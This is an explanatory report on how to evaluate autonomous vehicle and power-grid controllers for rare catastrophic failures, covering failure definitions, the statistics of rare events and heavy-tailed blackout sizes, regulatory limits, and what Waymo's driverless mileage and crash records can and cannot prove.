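# Evaluating Autonomous Controllers on Rare Catastrophic Events That Operating Records Barely Contain

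## Why operating records say little about the worst failures

An autonomous controller is software that chooses the actions of a vehicle or a power grid without waiting for a person to approve each one. Engineers write some controllers as rules and calculations, train others on data, and often combine the two methods. Before such software takes over a taxi fleet or part of a national grid, someone has to estimate how often it will fail badly. The obvious evidence is the operating record, which includes miles driven, hours run and accidents. This record is good enough for estimating the rate of common failures, such as dents and brief overloads, but usually not the rate of disasters. Two years without a disaster are likely whether the true rate is one every ten years or one every thousand years, so a two-year record does little to show which rate is correct.

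### What the controllers observe and decide

A self-driving car observes the road through cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their return. Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, describes software that compares these readings with a detailed map made beforehand. The software identifies nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, predicts the paths each might take, and chooses a trajectory, speed and lane. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that a separate layer then checks the trajectory the learned model proposes. It also gives an example of an unusual situation a car can meet, in which a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane past it is clear. A controller that looked only for free space would keep driving in that situation.

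A catastrophic failure on the road is a crash that kills or maims, and it need not begin with the controller's mistake. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The car stopped and then attempted to pull over, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, a filing with the American road-safety regulator. The pedestrian was under one of its tyres, and the car dragged them about 20 feet, as Fortune (2023) reported. Pulling out of traffic after a collision is normally sensible, but it is about the worst thing to do when a person is under the car.

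*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of simulated power grids built with companies that run real ones. Every five minutes of a simulated month, the controller reads the output of each generator, the demand at each point, and the status and capacity of each line. It can then switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation, raise or lower a fossil-fuel plant's output, cut back a wind or solar plant, or use a battery. A substation with seven things attached to it allows 55 switching actions, and in the larger grids a single substation can have over 65,000 configurations. The simulated grid collapses, the equivalent of a blackout, when demand goes unmet or part of the network is disconnected from the rest.

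*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (Papalia, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) notes that learned controllers of this sort have had few field deployments, but controllers that calculate their actions from a model of the grid are already in use. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, had installed 18 automatic zone controllers by the end of 2024, each covering about ten substations. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, by Parisot (2025), places them between the protection devices, which act in milliseconds, and the control room, which plans minutes to days ahead. In an earlier RTE design, described in *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, a local controller sends orders to a battery and to power plants every five seconds without using a forecast, and a scheduler above it plans ahead.

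### How a grid fails

The simplest problem is too much current in a line. The line heats up, expands and sags towards the ground, where it can cause a short-circuit. To prevent this, automatic switches called protection relays disconnect a line that stays overloaded for too long. On the French high-voltage grid, the limit ranges from a few seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the size of the overload, according to RTE's *Safety Report 2024* (2025). The power that the line carried then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn and be disconnected by their own relays. A sequence of outages in which each makes the next more likely is called a cascade, and it can happen even when every relay works as its designers intended.

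Operators guard against cascades with N-1 analysis, in which they make sure the grid would survive each possible single failure. This analysis does not cover combinations of failures.

Voltage is a separate problem. In an alternating-current grid, some power flows back and forth in every cycle to build up and take down the electric and magnetic fields in lines, transformers and motors. This reactive power does no work at the far end, but an area's voltage falls when it has too little and rises when it has too much. If a region loses a power station and has to bring in reactive power from next door, its voltage drops. Transformers that supply customers automatically adjust to keep the customers' voltage up, but this draws more current, which lowers the region's voltage a little further. Below a critical level, the lines can't carry any more power and the voltage collapses. France has automatic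 schemes that cut off just enough customers to stop this.

Voltage rises too high when power stations and other equipment can't absorb all the reactive power that underground cables and lightly loaded lines produce. The excess voltage wears out equipment, and relays may disconnect a plant to protect it.

Generators can also fall out of step. In Europe they all turn at a common frequency of about 50 hertz. A short circuit makes a nearby generator speed up, and if the relays don't clear the fault quickly, it may fail to get back in step with the others. The disturbance can then spread to them, so protection devices split the network into zones to isolate the affected one.

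### Counting failures

A scenario is the full sequence of outside conditions that a controller faces in one test. For a car, it includes the behavior of other people and the road and weather conditions throughout a drive. For a power grid, it includes the demand, weather and breakdowns over a period of time. The operating distribution describes how likely different scenarios are in real use, and its tail contains the rare, extreme ones. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a scenario drawn from the operating distribution ends in the failure that the evaluator has defined.

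In an invented example, a car approaches a crossing. A pedestrian steps out in 1 approach out of 100, a parked van hides the view in 1 out of 10, and the road is icy in 1 out of 10. The controller can handle any two of these conditions together, but the car hits the pedestrian when all three coincide. If the three are independent, the probability p of a collision on each approach is 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000.

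Monte Carlo testing draws scenarios at random from the operating distribution, runs the controller in each, and counts the failures. If k of n runs fail, the estimate of p is k/n. In 1,000 runs of the crossing, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures. In 100,000 runs, the tester should expect ten, give or take three, which is a relative error of about a third. When p is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(np). An operating record is much the same kind of test, except that no one chose the draws or can repeat them.

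### Why the record misleads

The shortage of trials in the crossing example is worse in real driving. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise estimated in a filing with NHTSA that its software could produce another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range. An accident with a similar beginning has since happened in Dallas, where a man died in August 2026 after a car struck him and he hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

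Grid records cover every hour, but Papalia and colleagues point out that a handful of peak hours each year matter most for planning. A record that counts only blackouts also omits dangerous hours in which no blackout occurred. Between March and June 2024, RTE found 18 situations, about 40 hours in all, in which a hazard on the network could have challenged the safety of the system.

Common causes pose a different difficulty, which more miles reduce less than one might think. A common cause is one event that stresses many vehicles or grid components at the same time, like the power outage that left driverless cars stuck around San Francisco in December 2025. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars works in one city every day for a year, and each day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a citywide outage. The record holds 365,000 car-days, but because an outage affects all 1,000 cars at once, it holds only 365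 trials for outages. There is a 69% chance that the record contains no outage at all.

Grid components can also fail or stop together. Many French wind and solar plants now shut down at the same moment when the market price drops below zero, because their contracts encourage it. RTE, the French grid operator, puts the resulting swings at up to around 12 gigawatts. The fast reserve that continental Europe keeps for a sudden loss is 3 gigawatts, enough to cover two large reactors. Operators know of the price-driven shutdowns a day ahead and prepare for them, so they are not an imminent blackout risk. But anyone who had estimated the risk by assuming that plants stop independently would have thought such a swing practically impossible.

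More driving helps with a shortage of trials, and more days and cities help with common causes, but neither gives any warning of a failure mechanism that has not yet appeared. France built its automatic voltage defences against low voltage, one of them after an incident in January 1987 and two more in 2009 and 2015. The last two have not had to act since March 2020. Meanwhile, the risk has been shifting towards high voltage as more cables run underground and more small plants feed the local networks, which since 2023 have been sending reactive power up into the transmission grid all year round. RTE notes that overvoltage appears to have caused the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Decades of accurate records about low voltage would have been of little use for assessing that risk. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about prediction software,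 where the possible future that matters may be missing from the model altogether.

### The curse of rarity

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) names and formally defines the shortage of information. Dangerous events are rare and also scattered over a space of very many variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of everybody nearby, so most of the data contain almost nothing about them. Liu and Feng attribute the problem to this, not to the shape of the distribution, which people in the field often describe as a "long tail" of strange events. In perception tasks, common examples can outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for unbalanced data handle ratios up to about a thousand to one. The dangerous event is also often a run of errors, which is much rarer than a single error. For example, misreading an object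 in many consecutive camera frames may cause a crash, even though misreading it in one frame may be harmless.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) distinguishes the curse of dimensionality, which comes from the number of variables, from the curse of rarity. The number of samples needed to cover a space of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of variables. Counting failures doesn't require covering the space, since the error formula above depends only on n and p. But with many variables, there is no easy way to tell where the failures lie and test there instead.

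Liu and Feng's theorem is about how neural networks learn. Training makes small corrections to a network's parameters and estimates the right correction at each step, the gradient, by averaging over a batch of examples. Y is the contribution of one example, and B is the set of rare critical events, which has probability 10^−r (r is 6 for one-in-a-million events). Liu and Feng compare the plain average of Y with a filtered average, which replaces Y with zero for every ordinary example. They assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the squared size of a contribution is uncorrelated with whether the example is critical. In symbols, the second assumption is E[Y² · 1_B] = E[Y²] · P(B), where 1_B is 1 for critical examples and 0 for the rest.

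Under these assumptions, both averages estimate the same true gradient, μ, but the plain average has at least 10^r times the variance of the filtered one. For a single example, the filtered variance is E[Y²] · P(B) − μ². Because P(B) is less than 1, this is at most P(B) · (E[Y²] − μ²), where E[Y²] − μ² is the plain variance. The ordinary examples therefore add noise but no signal, and when the events are one in a million, they make the variance at least a million times larger.

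The factor of 10^r is the ratio of the plain variance to the filtered variance, so the plain variance itself grows that fast only if the filtered variance holds steady as the events get rarer, which Liu and Feng expect. If the typical size of Y stays fixed instead, the plain variance hardly changes, but the true gradient shrinks towards zero and disappears in the noise, so learning is no easier.

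The factor depends on the assumption about sizes. If each ordinary example contributed exactly zero, instead of zero on average, filtering would change nothing and the factor would disappear. This is the case when counting crashes, since a safe run adds exactly zero to the count. Liu and Feng expect the assumption to hold roughly at the start of training, while the network's parameters are still random, and they don't regard it as strictly necessary in practice. The theorem therefore explains why it is hard to train a controller on rare events, or to train simulated traffic to provoke them, as in Liu and Feng's example. It can't be used to calculate how many miles an evaluator needs to drive.

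The safer a controller is, the more driving it takes to measure how often it fails. If a controller fails a tenth as often, an evaluator needs ten times as many trials to measure its failure probability with the same relative error. Waymo reports a serious-injury crash rate less than a tenth that of human drivers, so measuring its rate equally well takes more than ten times the mileage. Simulation doesn't remove the problem. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that commercial driving software fails far less often than the standard driver models that researchers practise on. In 2024 Liu and Feng said that a proper road test would need hundreds of millions of miles, which they called impractical. Waymo has since passed 200 million, but it kept changing the software along the way.

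Evaluators therefore begin by defining the failure and the rate they would accept, and by working out how much they can prove from the operating record. They then reconstruct past blackouts and crashes, generate extreme conditions that the record lacks, and search for scenarios in which the controller fails. Finding a failure doesn't show how often it would happen, so they estimate its frequency separately. They use importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference, or splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. Grid cascades need some specialized methods. The resulting estimates can be precise and still badly wrong, so evaluators check them before deciding whether to deploy the controller.

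## Defining the failure and the rate that would be acceptable

The claim that a controller is "safe in extreme events" is too vague to test. An evaluator first has to specify what counts as a failure, how to measure exposure, which conditions the claim covers, what rate is acceptable and how much confidence the evidence must give. For a car, the claim might be that in San Francisco, in any weather except ice and snow, this version of the software is involved in fewer than one serious-injury crash per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. For a grid, it might be that, given the weather and demand expected in the 2030s, this controller allows fewer than one blackout of over a million customers per 50 grid-years (a grid-year is one grid running for one year), with 95% confidence.

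*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* expresses this kind of claim as E[f(x)] < θ, where x is a scenario drawn from the operating distribution, f(x) is 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the acceptable limit. The left side is the failure probability, p. If f(x) is instead the number of deaths or the amount of electricity lost, the left side is the expected harm per scenario. The confidence level caps the risk of a false pass, so at 95%, a controller whose true rate is at or above θ has at most a 5% chance of passing. Proving that a rate is below a low limit takes an enormous number of miles.

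A controller's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is meant to operate in. In the crossing example, the car hits the pedestrian only when the road is icy, so excluding icy roads from the domain cuts p from one in 10,000 to zero without any change to the software. The exclusion is reasonable if the car can recognise ice and stop driving. But ice can form during a trip, so the claim also has to cover what happens when the car is outside its domain.

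The unit of exposure also matters. *Towards provable probabilistic safety* cites limits of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft and 5 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per head of population for driverless cars. Half the respondents in a survey found the driverless car limit acceptable. Comparing the two limits requires knowing how much each person travels. A rate per mile is also the same whether 1,000 cars fail in one hour or on different days over several years, although only failures in the same hour could block every ambulance route in a city.

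### What counts as a failure

Crashes of any kind accumulate fastest, but most are minor, and a change that prevents minor crashes may not prevent deaths. Deaths are rarer, and whether a crash kills someone depends partly on luck, such as the victim's age or the distance to a hospital. Counting serious injuries is a compromise, because they are more common than deaths and closer to the harm people care about than crashes in general.

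The Cruise crash in San Francisco fits none of these measures well. A count of all crashes gives it the same weight as a bump in a car park, and a count of crashes that the software started leaves it out because a human driver hit the pedestrian first. An evaluator would have to measure the harm that the car added by dragging the pedestrian after the first impact.

The European Union's approval rule for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, lets the manufacturer choose the measure. Guidance on the rule from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lists fatality rate, injury rate, collision rate and impact energy as options. Impact energy is useful in simulations, which calculate speeds but not injuries. The JRC also warns that crash databases record severity in different ways and contain few of the most severe events, which makes comparisons with human drivers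 least reliable for the worst crashes.

The main measures of a grid failure's severity are the load disconnected, in megawatts, and the energy not supplied, in megawatt-hours, which also accounts for duration. Losing 1,000 megawatts for half an hour and losing 50 megawatts for ten hours both leave 500 megawatt-hours unsupplied, but the first may stop a city's trains and the second may affect only one town. Cost also depends on more than the energy not supplied, since even a short blackout can be very expensive for a factory without backup power.

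Counting every disconnection as a failure would misclassify some successful rescues. France's automatic defences deliberately cut off some customers to stop a voltage collapse. A yes-or-no measure of failure therefore needs a minimum disconnection size, and the choice of that size can change which controller looks better.

### Measuring how close a run came to failure

A yes-or-no result discards much of the information a simulation produces. Suppose the car at the crossing stops 6 metres from the pedestrian in one run and 20 centimetres away in another. Both runs count as successes, but the second strongly suggests where to look for a collision. Evaluators therefore define a continuous margin, m(x), which is positive when the controller avoids failure and falls to zero at the point of failure. An optimiser can search for scenarios that lower the margin, and splitting can use a series of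 margins, such as 5 metres, 2 metres and half a metre, as intermediate stages before a crash.

The simplest margin for a car is the minimum distance to anyone else during the run. Another is time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The European Union's rule uses this second margin for vehicles that cut in front of the car. If v is the closing speed, β the braking deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time it takes to reach full braking, the distance needed is about v²/(2β) + v(ρ + τ/2). Dividing by v gives the shortest time to collision at which braking can still prevent a crash:

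v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

For an ordinary passenger car, the rule sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. The car must avoid the collision if it has more time than that and the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

A badly chosen margin can misdirect a search. A car following 2 metres behind a lorry at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, yet it will crash if the lorry brakes. Minimum distance can't distinguish a light touch from a fatal impact, since the distance is zero in both cases, so evaluators may give collisions negative values based on impact speed.

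On a grid, a voltage margin can be the gap between the lowest voltage in the run and the level at which the voltage collapses, or the extra demand a region could take before collapsing. Both measure how close the grid is to a low-voltage failure. In an overvoltage event like the one that appears to have caused the Iberian blackout, the first margin would grow as the danger increased. The evaluator needs one margin for the low-voltage limit and another for the high-voltage limit, and should use whichever is smaller.

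### Why the largest blackouts matter so much

Even a good definition of failure leaves out how bad the failures are, and for blackouts the range is enormous. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, analysed American disturbance reports from 2002 to 2018. Above about 140,000 customers, blackout sizes fit a Pareto distribution:

P(S > x) = (x/x_min)^−α

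Here S is the size of a blackout, x_min is the smallest size the formula covers, and α, the Pareto index, sets how quickly larger events become rarer. The fitted index for blackouts was 1.31, with a standard error of 0.08, compared with 1.37 for the populations of American cities.

With an index α of 1.37, the chance that a blackout exceeds 100 times the minimum size is 100^−1.37, or about 0.18%. When α is above 1, events larger than x account for a share (x/x_min)^−(α−1) of the total expected loss, here 100^−0.37, or about 18%. Blackouts this large, fewer than one in 500, therefore account for almost a fifth of the expected loss. With the blackout index of 1.31, the share rises to 24%, and moving that index by one standard error either way gives a range of 17% to 35%.

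This makes averages unreliable. The mean size is α/(α−1), or 3.7, times the minimum, while half of all blackouts are below 1.7 times the minimum. A record of 100 blackouts has an 83% chance of containing none above 100 times the minimum, and the average from a record without one is typically about 18% too low. A single blackout of 1,000 times the minimum would add 10 times the minimum to the average and nearly quadruple it. Because the index is below 2, the variance is infinite and the usual error formula doesn't apply, so halving the error takes about 13 times as many blackouts instead of four times as many.

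The formula can't hold for all sizes, though. A thousand times the American minimum is 140 million customers, close to the number in the whole country, and about 8% of the calculated loss lies beyond that point. An evaluator has to cap the distribution, and the choice of cap affects the calculated loss.

Evaluators can supplement the average with the expected loss beyond a quantile, which is the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. In the Pareto example, the worst 1% of blackouts start at 29 times the minimum size and average 107 times. The fraction has to be small enough to isolate the disasters. Suppose controller A loses 1,000 megawatt-hours in one month out of 100, and controller B loses 100,000 in one month out of 10,000. Both lose 10 megawatt-hours a month on average. Both also average 1,000 over their worst 1% of months, because B loses nothing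 in nearly all of those months. Over the worst 0.01% of months, B's average loss is 100 times A's.

### Why blackout sizes have a heavy tail

One explanation is that grids run near a critical load, at which each line failure causes one more on average. Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018), in *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models*, studied a model of this kind. Each of N lines has a random amount of spare capacity. An initial disturbance adds a little load to every line, and each line that fails adds a little more to the lines still working. Under critical conditions, the chance that at least k lines fail is roughly proportional to k^−1/2 when k is large but well below N.

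That corresponds to a Pareto index of 0.5, and any index of 1 or less implies an infinite average. Nesti and colleagues object that the tail of the real data has an index above 1. The comparison is not exact, because size is measured in failed lines in the critical-load model and in customers in the American data. Sloothaak and colleagues studied a version of the model in which surviving lines share the failed lines' load equally. They found that the power law generally holds only for cascades much smaller than √N, where N is the number of lines in the grid. For a grid of 10,000 lines, √N is 100.

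Nesti and colleagues propose that the heavy tail of blackout sizes comes from the spread of city sizes. When a cascade splits the grid into islands, the island containing a very large city loses the power that the city was importing. The shortage is roughly proportional to the city's population. Because a few cities are vastly larger than the rest, a few blackouts are vastly larger too, even if the cascades are short. In simulations of the German grid, a single disconnection of this kind was involved in nearly 98% of blackouts under moderate loading and in 90% under high loading.

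The German model has fewer than 600 nodes, too few to reproduce the Pareto tail itself. The close match between the American indices is suggestive, but the disturbance reports include storm damage as well as cascades. A hurricane that hits a large city cuts off many customers whether or not a cascade follows, which could partly explain the match.

If critical loading is responsible, a controller that keeps the grid well below the critical point should make very large blackouts disproportionately rarer. In the city-size model, reducing the load on lines lowers the frequency of large blackouts only modestly and leaves the index unchanged. Until better evidence distinguishes between the two explanations, a fall in small blackouts is weak evidence of a fall in large ones.

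### Limits that regulators and operators use

The European Union's rule gives an acceptable rate only in a footnote, which suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. In 10 million hours, a car averaging 20 miles an hour would cover 200 million miles, and one averaging 60 would cover 600 million. The footnote gives no confidence level and no limit on the deaths in a single event. According to the JRC, the figure comes from aggregated accident data and doesn't reflect how well a careful driver performs, which the rule also tells manufacturers to consider.

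The same rule includes pass-or-fail requirements that are much easier to test. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, as the parked van does in the crossing example, the car only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A collision can therefore be acceptable in the scenario test and still count towards the fatality rate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds a stricter requirement for automated valet parking, where cars may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions in the direction of driving, although no finite number of tests can prove a collision rate of zero.

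The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's and were expected to enter into force within about a month. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date. The law firm Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer must show that the risk is not unreasonable, but the draft sets no rate above which the risk of a rare disaster is unreasonable. Failures of a whole fleet are still under discussion. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for them, in candidate amendments listed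 by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

ISO 21448, an international standard, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. Manufacturers who follow it set their own acceptance criterion, since the standard gives no universal rate, and work out how much testing would support that criterion. The JRC refers them to an annex of the standard that describes how to reduce the testing by splitting a failure into several smaller ones that must happen together. If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, and their misses are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. But dense fog can impair both at once, so the true rate could be far higher.

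Grid operators rely mainly on the N-1 rule, which lists single failures to check without assigning them probabilities. A grid with 1,000 components needs 1,000 checks, while checking every pair would take 499,500 and every group of three about 166 million. Operators can add pairs that are likely to fail together, such as two lines on the same towers, but the basic rule treats a line in a storm the same as a line on a calm day. It also sets no limit on how often a larger combination of failures may cause a blackout, or on how large that blackout may be.

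Many planners set a separate limit on generation shortages. A traditional North American target is one day of shortage in ten years. This rate doesn't distinguish small shortages from large ones, and it excludes cascades that begin with network faults while generation is plentiful.

### Human drivers as the standard

The case for requiring a controller to be better than a human driver is that society already accepts the risk of human driving, and crash records give at least a rough measure of it. If a controller would halve the number of deaths, delaying it until it is perfect would lead to more deaths.

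The average driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales considered three standards: safer than the average driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, and as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault. Some of the people they consulted thought all three too low. The European Transport Safety Council wants limits stricter than the current level of safety, based on recent accidents in the same kind of service. Fairness also matters, because a controller could reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians.

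The UN's benchmark is a competent and careful driver, which excludes drunk drivers, but somebody still has to decide what that driver could do. Draft UN guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea, without recommending a single method. An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, is more concrete. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes how the regulation uses two models of driver behaviour to separate preventable motorway accidents from unpreventable ones. This makes individual scenarios testable, but it doesn't require the controller to prevent crashes in the hardest scenarios, where a machine that reacts faster than a person might reasonably be expected to prevent some.

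Human drivers are an even weaker benchmark for failures that affect a whole fleet, because millions of people don't all receive the same faulty software update. Suppose human drivers kill 50 people a year in a city. A driverless fleet doing the same driving kills 20 a year in ordinary crashes, but each year it also has a 1% chance of a bad update that kills 1,000. It averages 30 deaths a year, fewer than the human drivers, and has a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without such an update. An evaluator who finds the risk of a bad update unacceptable needs to limit it separately, for example by capping the expected deaths in the worst 1% of years.

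## What a record of safe operation can prove

A controller that has never failed has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate could be well above that. A clean record can only set an upper limit. Suppose a controller has gone through n independent scenarios without failing. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence finds the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

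(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p were larger than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator rules out those values. In the crossing example, showing that p is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 approaches without a collision. The rule also works for rates, with n counted in miles or years.

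The 5% risk of a false pass applies to every test. If 20 companies each test a controller whose true rate is exactly at the limit, on average one will pass. The same applies when one company tests 20 versions and publishes only the best result.

### Miles without a death, years without a blackout

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to American roads, where about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the required distance of 275 million miles without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. That time estimate is now out of date, since Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million miles in three months.

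The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. After one death, the exact upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the required distance grows to 435 million miles. After two deaths, it grows to 578 million. Measuring the rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, takes about 96 deaths, because the 95% margin of error after k deaths is roughly 1.96/√k of the rate, which is 0.2 when k is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

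Safe operation is harder to prove for power grids because there are so few of them. Twenty years without a major blackout rules out only rates above 3/20 a year, or one blackout every six or seven years. A grid that averages one every ten years would still have a 14% chance of going 20 years without one. Supporting the claim of fewer than one large blackout per 50 grid-years would take 150 grid-years without one. Eight grids could supply that in 19 years, but only if they all used the same controller and their blackouts were independent. But neighbouring grids share storms and power lines, and few grids still have the power plants they had 19 years ago.

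Evaluators can also go wrong by using the standard textbook interval, which extends a multiple of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) on either side of the observed failure fraction, p̂. With no failures, p̂ and the interval's width are both zero, which implies certainty that the controller never fails. With one failure, the interval's 95% upper limit is 2.6/n, far below the exact 4.7/n. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) compares several intervals and finds that this one can cover the true value less often than its stated confidence level. The exact interval, which comes from the binomial distribution, always reaches that level but is somewhat too wide.

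Bai and Lam point out that it is circular to trust the textbook interval once there are about 30 failures, because treating 30 observed failures as proof that about 30 were expected already relies on the approximation in question. Published limits can differ because a two-sided interval divides the 5% between its two ends, which makes its upper limit 3.7/n after a clean record.

### What 271 million driverless miles settle

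By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

The difference between Waymo's injury crash rate and the human rate is far too large to be luck. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer, which implies about 180 crashes against about 1,020. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it reports 95% fewer, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 against 58. The exact 95% upper limit on a count of 3 is 7.8, less than a seventh of the human figure.

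The comparison also depends on whether the human crash rates are a fair benchmark. Police never hear about many human crashes, while Waymo has to report even light contact. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for these unreported crashes. It doesn't adjust the rate for serious crashes, which probably makes its own cars look slightly worse. It also weights the human rates by where its cars drive, but it can't yet match the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night.

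An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers first had to reconcile the federal reports on driverless cars with the much less complete ones on human drivers. Other operators don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

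Splitting an operating record by crash type or city weakens the evidence because each part contains few crashes. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13, and the difference isn't statistically significant. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes, which its chart shows as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance, and a controller as dangerous as a human driver would have a 15% chance of having none. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on Waymo's rate in Atlanta is 0.35 serious-injury crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

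### Counting the deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Public reports describe three fatal crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Understanding AI newsletter article *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes this crash as typical of Waymo's in that a human driver was breaking the rules.

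In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, fell into the path of another car and died. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes Brad Templeton, a columnist and former Waymo adviser, as writing that Waymo was "apparently not at fault". In the third crash, in Dallas in August 2026, another car hit the man first. That crash happened after the period that the 271.3 million miles cover.

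Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, with an exact 95% interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The record is therefore compatible with a rate a tenth of Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or more than twice that figure. The comparison is rough because the national figure includes freeways, which Waymo's analysis leaves out, and counts deaths, while Waymo counts its own vehicles' involvement in crashes. The second difference matters because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo notes that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

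A comparison that leaves out crashes caused by other people has to leave them out of both Waymo's rate and the human rate. Waymo's fatal crashes would then fall to zero, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles. The human rate would also fall, since many of the people in fatal crashes were blameless too.

Fault is also a poor guide to what the controller contributed. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four, apart from one unusual case. A routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto Route 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in a traffic lane just past an entrance ramp. After more than two minutes, an SUV steering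 around it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison excludes freeway crashes and, to match how police count human crashes, those in which its car isn't hit. The comparison would therefore omit this serious crash, which began with the controller's mistake, because it happened on a freeway and nothing hit the Waymo.

### New software and new places

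The rule of three assumes that all n trials tested the same controller. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported a warning from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. A Waymo car today may behave differently from the ones that drove many of the miles in Waymo's record.

Waymo (2026) put its total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so it drove about 50 million in the three months before that. If only those miles represent the current software, and nobody died in them, they rule out fatality rates above 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human average. If the software changes every month, each version drives about 17 million miles. A version ten times as deadly as the average human driver would have a 16% chance of causing no deaths in that month.

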